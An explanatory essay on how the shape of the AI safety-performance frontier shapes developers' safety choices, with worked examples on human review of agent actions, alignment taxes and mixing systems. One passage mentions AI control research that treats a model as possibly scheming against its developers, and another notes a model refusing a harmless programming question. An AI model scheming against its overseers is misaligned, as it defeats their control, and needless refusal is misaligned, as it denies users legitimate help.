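# How the shape of the AI safety-performance frontier affects the safety developers choose

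## What does it mean to trade safety against performance?

AI developers can usually make a system safer by giving up some of the benefit they get from it. They can test it for longer before release, keep it off the internet or have a person approve its actions. Each of these takes time or money, or makes the system less useful. Economists analyze such choices by asking which combinations are attainable and which of those the chooser prefers. For AI, the best attainable combinations of safety and performance form the safety-performance frontier, and its shape affects how much safety a developer chooses.

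Safety, written s, is the probability that a deployed system causes no catastrophe. Performance, written p, is the value the developer gets from the system if there is no catastrophe. A system that would be very valuable but will probably cause a catastrophe has a high p and a low s. The frontier, written p = F(s), is the highest performance that present techniques can achieve at each level of safety. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive model of competition between AI developers, draws the frontier this way and compares it to the trade-off between risk and return in stock-market investing.

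*There’s probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* argues that the frontier slopes downward because, for almost any goal and almost any agent that achieves it safely, there is another agent that achieves even more of it unsafely. A developer who insists on safety therefore has to pass over some of the agents that would perform best. The argument doesn't establish how steeply the frontier falls, which a developer needs to know.

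### A firm that reviews its agents' actions

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks such as writing code or sorting email with little supervision. A firm that deploys them must decide how many of their actions a person reviews before they take effect. Such decisions are already common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and agents, and reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, is working autonomously for longer.

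Suppose the firm's reviewers can tell which actions are most dangerous and check those first. Let r be the share of actions they review. Review delays an action until it is worthless, so performance is p = 1 − r. Let safety be s = √r. These formulas are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and they are far too pessimistic at one end, where no review means certain catastrophe. Reviewing the most dangerous 4% of actions raises s from 0 to 0.2. Raising s from 0.8 to 1 requires reviewing the last 36%, most of which are harmless. Since r = s², the firm's frontier is p = 1 − s².

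Now suppose the reviewers pick actions at random, and that reviewing a quarter of them provides only a quarter of the safety. The firm then has s = 0.25 and p = 0.75, while a firm that reviewed the most dangerous quarter would have s = 0.5 at the same performance. The first firm is inside the frontier. It could double s without lowering p, or it could hold s at 0.25 by reviewing only the most dangerous 6% of actions and raise p to about 0.94. A developer trades safety against performance only once it can no longer improve one without reducing the other.

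Applying a safety measure more widely than necessary can waste a lot of money. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, considers a measure that makes an action a hundred times as expensive. Applying it to every action multiplies a firm's total costs by a hundred, while applying it only to the 0.1% of actions where a catastrophe could start raises them by roughly 10%. The saving is possible only if the danger is concentrated and somebody can tell where. Gooen expects that, with decent effort, the danger will be concentrated, but accepts that risk could be too widely spread.

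### The marginal cost of safety and the "safety tax"

The marginal cost of safety is the performance a developer gives up for a little more safety, which is the steepness of the frontier at the developer's current position. The marginal cost is 2s on the frontier p = 1 − s². Adding 0.01 of safety lowers performance by about 0.004 at s = 0.2 and by about 0.016 at s = 0.8.

AI researchers more often talk about an "alignment tax" or "safety tax", usually meaning the total a developer gives up to have a safe system instead of an unsafe equivalent. For a firm at s = 0.5 in the example, the tax is 0.25, because its performance is 0.75 and would be 1 with an unreviewed system. Its marginal cost at that point is 1. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) defines the safety tax as the "marginal cost" of deploying an aligned system over an equivalent unaligned one, but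 the difference between two whole systems is a total.

They credit the idea to Paul Christiano, who researches alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019) shares the slides of a conference talk that mapped the field. In a comment below the slides, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, explained the alignment tax on that map as "extra technical cost for safety".

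Two years later Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured such a tax. They gave their language models a prompt containing fourteen conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate, and compared the models' scores with and without it. On two programming tests, the smaller models did markedly worse with the prompt, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better, so for them the tax was negative. On Lambada, a language test, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size. A prompt is a light intervention, and Askell and colleagues cautioned that more intensive ones might still reduce performance.

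*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) then divided the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. Leike proposed measuring it by the extra computing needed to make up the loss. For example, if the safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to match the baseline, the tax is 100%. A development tax is the money and labour spent on alignment. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, Leike guessed that this was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay alignment adds before a model is deployed, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and about three by the time Leike wrote. All three taxes lower p, provided that p measures what the developer has left after its costs.

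Later writers have tried to make the notion more precise. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) lets the tax vary with the technology's capability, making it a curve rather than a single number. Young (2026) knew of no mathematical definition and proposed one in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* The definition treats safety and capability as directions inside a neural network and derives a tax rate from their overlap. At a rate of 0, a developer can improve safety without affecting capability, and at 1, any gain in safety requires a loss of capability.

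### How a developer picks a point

A frontier shows only which combinations of safety and performance are available to a developer. To predict which one the developer will choose, we also need to know its preferences. Two simple formulas for those preferences are enough for much of the analysis.

The first is a weighted sum, w × s + p. The weight w is the amount of performance the developer would give up for one unit of safety, and it is the same everywhere on the frontier. The developer adds safety until the performance lost per unit of added safety equals w. On p = 1 − s² that loss is 2s, so the developer chooses s = w/2. A developer with w = 1 picks s = 0.5 and reviews a quarter of its agents' actions. One with w = 1.6 picks s = 0.8 and reviews 64%. At w = 2 or above, the developer reviews everything and gets no value from its agents.

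The other formula is expected value, s × p, because the developer gets p with probability s and nothing otherwise. Under this formula, how much performance the developer will give up for more safety depends on its current s and p. An extra 0.01 of safety adds a 0.01 chance of getting p, so it is worth 0.01 × p. A loss of performance matters only if there is no catastrophe, so the developer multiplies the loss by s. It will therefore give up at most p/s in performance per unit of safety, and the best point is where the marginal loss of performance equals p/s. On the same frontier, this means 2s = (1 − s²)/s, which gives 3s² = 1 and s ≈ 0.58. The firm reviews a third of the actions and keeps two thirds of the performance.

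| Share of actions reviewed | Safety s | Performance p | Weighted sum with w = 1 | Expected value s × p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4% | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.16 | 0.192 |
| 16% | 0.40 | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.336 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 | **1.25** | 0.375 |
| 33% | 0.58 | 0.67 | 1.24 | **0.385** |
| 64% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.16 | 0.288 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In both cases, the developer stops adding safety when a bit more would require giving up as much performance as the developer is willing to sacrifice for it. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell compares the developer to a shopper who divides a budget between carrots and potatoes. The shopper has the right basket when a bit more money spent on carrots would add as much satisfaction as the same money spent on potatoes. The developer's rule requires a frontier like this one, where each further gain in safety takes a larger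 sacrifice of performance. On a frontier that bends the other way, the point that meets the same condition can be the worst one.

Maximizing s × p rests on the strong assumption that deploying nothing is as bad as a catastrophe, since both score zero. Trammell relaxes this assumption by adding a constant k, the fallback value, which is how much better the developer rates deploying nothing than suffering the catastrophe. The objective becomes s × (p + k). A larger k means the developer has more to lose in a catastrophe. With k = 1, the firm in the example therefore reviews two thirds of its agents' actions instead of one third, and s rises to about 0.82.

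### Other ways to measure safety and usefulness

Researchers sometimes define the two axes differently. Buck Shlegeris, in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), calls performance "usefulness" and gives several definitions of both terms. In one, safety is the probability that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe through misaligned actions, and usefulness is the probability that other people cause none. This suits a developer who fears that a more reckless competitor will catch up. If the two dangers are independent, the probability of avoiding both is s × p. If both are also unlikely, the product is close to s + p − 1 (0.98 × 0.97 is 0.9506, against 0.95), so the weighted sum with w = 1 would lead to nearly the same choice.

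Usefulness can also mean speed, measured as the developer's rate of progress compared with the rate if it ignored the danger from its own AI. A safety measure might then reduce usefulness by as much as a 20% slowdown would. The equivalent slowdown is easier to estimate than a probability of catastrophe, but as Shlegeris points out, the developer's preferences must then include a whole model of how going slower changes the risk.

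Redwood's research on AI control looks for ways to stay safe even if a model is scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. In this work, safety means how well things go if the model is scheming, and usefulness means how well they go if it is not. For cases where an outsider and the developer disagree about the risks, Shlegeris uses "safety" for what the outsider values and "usefulness" for what the developer's own decision procedure values.

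Shlegeris notes that which definition one uses hardly matters for a developer who chooses consistently, because one can rewrite the developer's preferences to fit. (Real developers may not be so consistent.) The frontier's apparent curvature, however, depends heavily on the measure. Jensen and colleagues, for instance, measure safety by the odds of avoiding a disaster, where odds of 4 mean a probability of four in five. On the earlier frontier, p = 1 − s², raising the probability of safety from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 lowers performance by 0.11, 0.13 and then 0.15. Raising the odds from 1 to 2, 3 and 4 covers the same range but lowers performance by 0.19, 0.12 and then 0.08. So for the same systems, each equal step in safety requires giving up more performance than the last if safety is measured as a probability, and less if it is measured as odds.

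If a firm restates its preferences in the new scale, it will still review a quarter of its agents' actions. If it instead maximises w × odds + p, it has different preferences and may choose a different system.

The shape of the frontier also depends on how performance is measured. Trammell measures capability by its value to the developer, and contrasts this with more conventional measures, which would include test scores. When a developer already gets nearly all the value it could from a system, gaining one more unit of value takes an enormous increase in capability as conventionally measured. A frontier drawn in test scores can therefore bend differently from one drawn in value, so saying that a frontier bows out or in means little without knowing what the axes measure.

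### Why a safer technique may not give safer systems

People who want safer systems can try to push the frontier outward or make the developer willing to sacrifice more performance for safety. Shlegeris calls the first "safety tech improvements" and the second "safety budget" increases. In the weighted sum, a bigger budget is a bigger w, which raises s on the frontier p = 1 − s². It is much less obvious how a better safety technique affects s.

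Suppose a new tool helps the firm's reviewers spot dangerous actions, so that half as many reviews give the same safety as before. If the firm still reviews a quarter of the actions, s rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. But it could instead review only an eighth of them, which would keep s at 0.5 and raise performance from 0.75 to 0.875, or it could review even fewer.

Modeling Cooperation tells the story on a larger scale, in which researchers find a way to align many AI systems with relatively little loss of performance and explain it to every relevant company and government. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as they were before the breakthrough. This is partly because of risk compensation, in which people take more risk because an activity has become safer. The companies use the new method to build more capable systems that they would previously have thought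 too dangerous to deploy.

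## How does the curvature of the frontier decide what a developer chooses?

A developer's response to a safety advance depends partly on its starting point, which depends on how the frontier curves. A frontier is concave, or bows out, if each further unit of safety lowers performance by more than the last. The frontier for the firm that reviews its agents' actions, p = 1 − s², is concave. A frontier is convex, or bows in, if each further unit lowers performance by less than the last. On the convex frontier p = (1 − s)², for example, raising s from 0 to 0.1 lowers performance by 0.19, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 lowers performance by only 0.01. The second derivative F″ is negative on a concave frontier and positive on a convex one.

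Some writers use "convex" and "concave" the other way round. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), a machine-learning paper, warns that a weighted sum can't find solutions in "concave regions" of a frontier, which are called convex here. Machine-learning researchers often plot errors, which they want to make small, and reversing both axes turns a convex curve into a concave one.

### Gradual adjustments and sudden jumps

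On the bowed-out frontier, a developer that maximizes the weighted sum w × s + p chooses s = w/2. If w rises from 0.9 to 1.1, perhaps because customers have started asking about accidents, s rises from 0.45 to 0.55.

On the bowed-in frontier, the marginal cost of safety is 2(1 − s), which equals 0.9 at s = 0.55. A developer with w = 0.9 that stopped there would be at its worst point on the frontier. It would score about 0.70, compared with 1 for no safety and 0.9 for complete safety. Adding safety would lower performance by less than the 0.9 per unit that safety is worth to the developer, and removing safety would raise performance by more than that. Its score therefore rises in either direction until it reaches an end of the frontier. Economists call a choice at the end of the range a corner solution.

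| Weight on safety w | Safety chosen on p = 1 − s² | Safety chosen on p = (1 − s)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 or 1 (a tie) |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 1 |

The ends can be less extreme than certain catastrophe and certain safety. If a developer will only consider systems with s between 0.95 and 0.99, and the frontier bows in over that range, the developer will choose 0.95 or 0.99.

Jumps make it hard to judge whether pressure on a developer is working. Suppose campaigners raise w from 0.5 to 0.9. On the bowed-out frontier, s rises from 0.25 to 0.45. On the bowed-in frontier, s stays at 0, and the campaigners may give up, although raising w by another 0.2 would move the developer from no safety to complete safety. Similarly, a developer at complete safety can seem just as hard to move when w is barely above 1, although a small drop in w would take it to no safety.

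Mathematicians have proved general versions of these results for problems with several objectives. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), which is about designing structures by computer, gives a theorem that every efficient point is the best choice for some weights if the attainable combinations form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays in the set. The set under a concave frontier is convex. If the set is not convex, there can be efficient points that are not the best choice for any weights. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat interface for problems with several objectives, calls these points "unsupported".

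A developer that maximizes a weighted sum of safety and performance will never build an unsupported design, even one that looks like a sensible compromise. Suppose a developer can build a fast design with s = 0.2 and p = 0.96, a careful one with s = 0.8 and p = 0.36, or a middle one with s = 0.5 and p = 0.60. Neither of the others beats the middle design on both safety and performance. But the middle design scores higher than the fast one only if w is above 1.2, and higher than the careful one only if w is below 0.8, and no w meets both conditions.

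A straight frontier, such as p = 1 − s, falls between the two cases. The developer chooses no safety if w is below 1 and complete safety if w is above 1. If w is exactly 1, all points on the frontier are equally good. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) illustrates this tie with a linear example. The example also includes curved objectives, which can make any point between the two ends the only best choice.

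### Why preferences matter as well as the frontier

A developer who maximizes expected value, s × p, has a curved objective. On the bowed-in frontier, expected value equals s(1 − s)², which is zero at s = 0 and s = 1 and highest at s = 1/3, where p is about 0.44. This developer therefore chooses a moderate level of safety on the same frontier where another developer would choose an extreme.

To see when this happens, write the objective as V = s × F(s). Its slope is F + sF′, so at a critical point, where the slope is zero, F′ = −F/s. The second derivative is V″ = 2F′ + sF″, which at that point becomes −2F/s + sF″. A critical point is a maximum if V″ is negative, which means

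F″ < 2F/s².

Any bowed-out frontier passes this test, because its F″ is negative. A bowed-in frontier passes if it doesn't bend too sharply. For example, p = (1 − s)² passes at s = 1/3, where F″ is 2 and the right-hand side is 8.

The right-hand side is the second derivative of the curve through all the combinations of s and p that the developer considers equally good. For expected value, this curve is p = c/s for some constant c, and its second derivative is 2p/s². The curve bows inward because a developer with little safety will give up a lot of performance for more safety. The test is therefore whether the frontier bends inward less than this curve does. For a weighted sum, the equally good combinations lie on a straight line, so any inward bend in the frontier fails the test.

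Passing the test shows only that nearby points are worse. A distant point may still be better, so a developer that maximizes expected value can also jump. If the developer also has a fallback value k, it maximizes s × (p + k). On the bowed-in frontier, raising k from 0 to 0.25 moves the choice smoothly from s = 1/3 to s = 1/2. Once k passes 0.25, the choice jumps to s = 1, where p = 0 and the developer deploys nothing useful. On the bowed-out frontier, the choice moves without a jump. It is s = √((1 + k)/3), which is about 0.65 at k = 0.25 and reaches 1 only when k = 2.

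### How far a little pressure moves the choice

Bowed-out frontiers also differ in how sharply they bend. In the family p = 1 − sⁿ/n, where n is greater than 1, a larger n gives a sharper bend. Performance falls at the rate sⁿ⁻¹ as safety rises. A developer that maximizes the weighted sum sets this rate equal to w, so it chooses s = w^(1/(n−1)) as long as w is no more than 1. At w = 1, it chooses complete safety for every n. If commercial pressure then lowers w to a positive value below 1, the developer chooses less safety, but the reduction is smaller when n is larger.

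| Frontier | Safety at w = 1 | Safety at w = 0.9 | Safety at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly straight (n = 1.1) | 1 | 0.35 | 0.001 |
| Moderately curved (n = 2) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Sharp elbow (n = 11) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

A developer whose w falls by a tenth cuts safety until the performance given up per extra unit of safety also falls by a tenth. On the nearly straight frontier, this rate hardly varies (it is already 0.79 at s = 0.1), so the developer has to cut safety a lot. On the frontier with an elbow, the rate falls from 1 to 0.35 between s = 1 and s = 0.9, so a tiny cut is enough. In general, a small change in w moves s by that change divided by the size of F″.

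The developer on the nearly straight frontier gives up about two thirds of its safety by moving away from s = 1, but this raises its weighted sum by only about 0.04. A fine of 0.04 for leaving that point would have kept it there. On such a frontier, slight pressure, whether commercial or for safety, therefore has a large effect on how much safety the developer chooses.

Research on elbows calls them knees. In *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions*, Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente (2025) describe a knee as a point where a small improvement in any objective means a large loss in at least one other, and they say there is no widely accepted way to measure this. One definition they review picks the point that is best for the largest number of weights, which suits the question of how pressure affects developers' choices. Suppose performance falls by 0.2 per unit of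 safety up to s = 0.9 and by 8.2 per unit after that. Every developer whose weight on safety, w, is between 0.2 and 8.2 then chooses exactly 0.9, although the most cautious of them values safety 41 times as much as the least cautious.

The market can also produce a kink, even if the technology has none. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a case where investment above some threshold drives certain competitors out. The marginal value of investing changes abruptly at the threshold, so a firm may invest exactly the threshold amount, or nothing if it is the one driven out.

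### Why frontiers bow out

A frontier bows outward when developers can take the most effective safety measures first. Suppose a firm's agents take 1,000 actions a day, and each review of an action takes away 0.05% of throughput, the amount of work the agents get done. Ten of the actions carry 60% of the expected harm, another 90 carry 30%, and the remaining 900 carry 10%. The average action in the first group is therefore about 540 times as dangerous as the average action in the last. Assume a review removes all the danger from an action.

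| Actions reviewed | Throughput lost | Expected harm removed | Throughput lost per 1% of harm removed, for the group just added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10 | 0.5% | 60% | 0.008% |
| Riskiest 100 | 5% | 90% | 0.15% |
| All 1,000 | 50% | 100% | 4.5% |

If reviewers picked actions at random, each 1% of harm removed would reduce throughput by 0.5%, and the line from no review to full review would be straight. The curved frontier begins and ends at the same points as this line, so its curvature comes entirely from the order in which actions are reviewed.

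The frontier has elbows at 10 and 100 reviewed actions. Suppose the actions would together carry a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody reviewed them. Safety is then 0.90 with no review, 0.96 after 10 reviews, 0.99 after 100 and 1 after all of them. A firm that maximizes s × p stops at 10, because the next 90 reviews would add 0.03 to safety and take 0.045 from performance. A firm with a fallback value k anywhere between about 0.54 and 43 reviews exactly 100, so firms with very different attitudes to catastrophe would run the same system.

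There is some evidence that danger is concentrated in this way. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message) by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. This only weakly supports the example, because an irreversible action isn't necessarily catastrophic. Emailing a customer, for instance, counted as irreversible. Anthropic's own model also classified each call in isolation, so it could miss harm that builds up over a series of innocent-looking steps.

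*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action as agents' tasks grow longer, and recommends matching the amount of review to an action's risk, reversibility and complexity. This advice assumes that developers and deployers can rank actions by risk. In practice, people may instead review the actions that are easiest to check. In Anthropic's data, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks aren't always the dangerous ones, but if people check the easy actions and let the hard ones through unchecked, they are inside the frontier and could have more safety for the same effort.

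Reviewing everything may also be worse than the table suggests. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that too many approval requests make reviews worse and agents less efficient. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires as requests mount, and finds that safety rises and then falls as the share of actions sent for review grows. If that happens at the firm, reviewing all 1,000 actions could be less safe than reviewing 100, while costing ten times as much. The last row of the table would then lie inside the frontier.

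Diminishing returns can bow a frontier out even without a ranking of actions. Jensen and colleagues assume that developers divide their computing power between safety and performance, and that each grows as a power of the computing devoted to it. Suppose both grow with the square root, and a developer has one unit of computing. If it uses 0.36 for safety and 0.64 for performance, it might get a performance of 0.8 and odds of 6 to 1 against a disaster. If it swaps the two amounts, it gets a performance of 0.6 and odds of 8 to 1. The full set of combinations forms a quarter of an ellipse, which bows out.

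In their model, higher performance can also make a system harder to keep safe. In a version where the odds of safety above are divided by performance, the frontier bows out until the odds reach about 7 to 1 and bows in after that. If the axis shows the probability of safety instead of the odds, the same frontier bows out until that probability passes 0.99.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, also derives an ellipse, but in a different way. Alignment training changes a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers with which it processes text, and developers usually limit how far the model can move from its starting point. Young again treats safety and capability as directions, and assumes the limit is a fixed distance. In the simplest case, the two directions are at right angles. A developer that moves the full distance towards safety gains 1 unit of safety and no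 capability. If it turns slightly towards capability, it can gain 0.2 units of capability and still gain 0.98 units of safety. But going from 0.8 to 1 unit of capability reduces the safety gain from 0.6 to 0. Young derives the curve by assuming that safety and capability are directions of this kind, and doesn't measure it in a trained model.

### Why fixed costs bow a frontier in

A developer may have to give up a lot of performance before it gets any extra safety. Suppose it must first build a monitoring system, which reduces performance by 0.3, and that each unit of safety then reduces it by another 0.2. The first 0.1 of safety reduces performance by 0.32 in total, while complete safety reduces it by only 0.5.

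At w = 0.4, each unit of safety is worth twice its running cost, but the developer still does nothing because complete safety would be worth 0.4 to it and cost 0.5 in total. At w = 0.6, it builds the system and chooses complete safety (s = 1). If it had already built the system for another purpose, such as catching fraud, it would choose complete safety at any w above 0.2. So two developers with the same priorities and technology can choose differently, one complete safety and the other none, because only the first has already paid the fixed cost.

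The frontier tends to bow in more when more of the expense of safety comes at the beginning. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes "once-and-done" problems from ongoing ones. Builders can prevent many fires with fire-resistant materials, which add little to the cost of a building once somebody has found them. Computer security needs continual work, because new technology brings new kinds of attack. Many problems are a mixture. For example, error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they still make every message slightly longer.

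Cotton-Barratt also draws contours of equal risk on a chart of safety spending against capability. The contours lie close together when people understand a danger well and extra safety comes mostly from adding backups. A developer that has already paid for moderate safety can then get much more safety for a little more money, as on a bowed-in frontier. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the contours for AI are far apart, because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is.

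A single developer can face both shapes. It may have to build a monitoring system before it can review anything, and then find that the first reviews do far more good than the later ones. The frontier bows in across the fixed cost and bows out beyond it. The developer either never starts or jumps over the bowed-in stretch and makes gradual adjustments on the far side. (A frontier may also have a flat stretch, where extra safety costs no performance.)

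### Mixing a safe system with a fast one

Developers can sometimes do better than a bowed-in stretch of the frontier by splitting work between two systems. Suppose a fast system has p = 1 and would carry a 2% risk of catastrophe if it did all of a firm's work, while a safe system has p = 0.5 and would carry a 0.2% risk. The frontier bows in between them, and the best single system with p = 0.75 has a risk of 1.7%. If the firm sends a random half of its tasks to each system, it gets the same p = 0.75 with a risk of about 1.1%. By changing the proportions, the firm can reach almost any point on the straight line between the two systems, which lies outside the bowed-in frontier.

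This works less well when the risks are large. Suppose the safe system would get through all the work without a catastrophe with probability 0.99, and the fast one with probability 0.5. A firm that splits its tasks evenly between them survives only if both halves of the work go well. If the risks of the tasks are independent, half the work succeeds with probability √0.99, or about 0.995, on the safe system and √0.5, or about 0.707, on the fast one. The firm's chance of survival is the product of the two, about 0.70, which is lower than the average of 0.745. Jensen and colleagues combine the risks from rival developers in the same way, multiplying the chances that each avoids a disaster.

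For any split, the firm's safety is a weighted geometric mean of 0.99 and 0.5, which is always below the ordinary average. The curve that mixing traces therefore still bows inward, though only very slightly when both systems are close to safe. A developer that maximizes a weighted sum never strictly prefers a random mixture to both pure systems, but one that maximizes expected value may. For example, if the fast system has p = 1 and the safe one has p = 0.5, their expected values are 0.50 and 0.495, while that of an even split is 0.70 × 0.75, or about 0.53.

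Sending the riskiest tasks to the safe system is much better than sending random ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, suppose the fast system would carry a 10% risk if it took them all, and the safe system is a tenth as risky on every action and half as productive. Giving the safe system 100 random actions lowers the total risk to 9.1%, while giving it the riskiest 100 lowers the risk to 1.9% at the same performance of 0.95. Using the safe system for everything would lower the risk only slightly more, to 1%, and would halve performance. Good routing therefore replaces the bowed-in stretch of frontier between the two systems with one that bows out.

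Some developers blend two models into one by averaging their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In Young's geometry, blends of a model from before alignment training and one from after it lie on a straight line inside the bowed-out frontier. These blends are good, but a single well-chosen system on the frontier is better.

Mixing also requires a developer to keep two systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that cost or complexity often forces developers to choose a single design. One of its examples is whether an AI system should reason in a form that people can read, which may make it safer but may also make it perform worse. A developer could in principle train a system of each kind and divide the work between them, but it would pay for much of the training twice. If it can afford only one, it can't use mixing to fill the gap where the frontier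 bows in between the two designs, and a small change in its priorities can make it switch from one design to the other.

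## Can some safety be had at no cost in performance?

On a frontier such as p = 1 − s², any extra safety lowers performance. A frontier can also have a flat stretch, where safety can increase without lowering performance.

Suppose the firm that reviews its agents' actions finds that customers don't collect the agents' work until the next morning. Reviewers can check the most dangerous 16% of actions overnight without delaying anyone, so only reviews beyond that reduce performance. Since safety is s = √r, it can rise from 0 to 0.4 while performance p stays at 1. Beyond that point, the frontier is p = 1.16 − s².

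A developer that maximizes w × s + p chooses an s of at least 0.4 if w is above zero, because safety up to that point raises its score without reducing performance. The frontier has an elbow there, where the performance lost per unit of added safety jumps from 0 to 0.8, so only a developer with w above 0.8 goes further. If w is zero, the developer is indifferent between all points on the flat stretch, so it may not pick the safest. A developer that maximizes expected value, s × p, prefers the safest of these points, because p is fixed at 1 there and its score rises with s.

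Safety and performance can also rise together. If reviewers catch mistakes that would have annoyed customers, the frontier might be p = 1 + 0.4s − s², which rises until s = 0.2 and then falls. Even a developer with w = 0 then chooses s = 0.2, because performance is highest there. The frontier can also have a flat stretch, where performance has reached a ceiling and taking more risk gains nothing.

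Suppose the firm hires more night staff, so that it can review 25% of actions before morning instead of 16%. The flat stretch then ends at s = 0.5.

| Weight on safety w | Safety, 16% of reviews free | Safety, 25% free | Performance, 16% free | Performance, 25% free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The least cautious developer was at the end of the flat stretch, the point beyond which more safety reduces performance. When the stretch gets longer, this developer moves to the new end, so its safety rises by the full amount. The most cautious developer was already well past the end, so it keeps the same level of safety and gains only performance. Research that lengthens the flat stretch therefore raises safety most among developers who go only as far as they can without reducing performance.

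### Why developers leave free safety unused

A safety measure that leaves test scores unchanged may still take engineering time or money, slow the system down or irritate users, all of which lower p. If setting up the overnight reviews lowers p by 0.05, a developer with w = 0.1 won't set them up, because 0.4 of safety is worth only 0.04 to it. A developer with w = 0.2 will, because the same safety is worth 0.08 to it.

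Some of these costs arise while a developer is looking for the right method. Safety training usually mixes examples of refused requests with ordinary examples so that the model doesn't lose its other abilities. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* that finding a good mixture takes a lot of work, because both the choice of ordinary examples and their share affect the result. Developers also alternate between searching for new attacks and training against them, so they may have to find a new mixture each time.

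The extra computing can be small. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) modifies safety training to protect a model's general abilities. Each training step took 5–8% longer than with no protection and needed about 3 GB more memory, but was roughly a fifth faster than with the standard form of protection. A company may spend more on adopting and testing such a method than on running it.

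Test results can miss problems that users complain about. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process will annoy programmers, but its score on a maths test won't change. Users also wait longer for answers if a model first reasons about whether each request is harmful. A developer that hears from its users every day may know about drawbacks that an outside researcher has missed, and may be right to reject a safety measure that seems not to reduce performance.

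A developer may also not have looked for ways to make its model safer without losing performance. VibeThinker-3B is a small open model that its makers optimized for reasoning. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, trained it further on only 30 prompts and reduced its rate of harmful output while largely keeping its accuracy in maths. That suggests the model could have been made safer at release with little loss of performance. The evidence is limited, though, because the same AI model judged the answers in training and in the final test, and it may have rewarded habits that another judge wouldn't count as safe.

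### Alignment windfalls

Some people who want safer AI hope to find "alignment windfalls", investments that a company expects to both help align AI and raise its profits within about a year. They argue that companies search hard for profitable ideas, but only among the ideas they know about, so anyone who discovers and publicizes a windfall can make AI safer without new laws or any sacrifice by companies. Proposed examples include tools that show what is happening inside a model, and AI research assistants that break a task into small steps users can check.

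A windfall corresponds to a stretch of the frontier where safety and performance rise together. The argument is right that even a developer with no interest in safety will adopt it, but that developer stops where performance peaks, which is at s = 0.2 on the frontier p = 1 + 0.4s − s². Reaching s = 0.8 takes a developer with w = 1.2, compared with 1.6 on the original frontier. The windfall makes high safety easier to reach, but most of the increase to 0.8 still depends on how much the developer cares about safety. If the developer would soon have found the windfall itself, publicizing it brings the gain forward by only a few months.

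The most commonly cited example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give the kind of answers people rate highly. It helped turn language models into products people would pay for, and it also taught them to refuse some harmful requests. The OLMo 3 models allow a rough check on whether later training for usefulness keeps adding safety, because their developers released a copy after each stage of training. Latif and colleagues found that, before these later stages, the 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the prompts in one test. After a first stage of training on example conversations, the rate was 3.0%. After two more stages, which used preferences and reinforcement learning, it was 3.9%. On a second test, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% and then rose to 9.8%. The first stage appears to have added safety without reducing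 performance, and the later stages reversed part of that safety gain. The stages differed in their data and aims, so these figures don't trace a single frontier.

Windfalls are also more likely for some kinds of safety than for others. Customers notice when a chatbot insults them or invents facts, and they will pay for a better one. They can't observe a drop in the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, so they have little reason to pay more for it.

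### A geometric theory of the tax

The elliptical frontier that Young derives also gives a way to calculate how much safety is free. If training can move the model a distance of at most B, and the angle between the safety and capability directions is α, the best combinations of a gain in safety, ΔS, and a gain in capability, ΔC, satisfy

ΔS = ΔC × cos α + √(B² − ΔC²) × sin α.

The tax rate is τ = cos² α. With capability unchanged (ΔC = 0), the most safety a developer can gain is B sin α, or B√(1 − τ). The table gives the values for B = 1.

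| Angle α | Tax rate τ | Safety gained with capability unchanged | Effect of a full step towards safety on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

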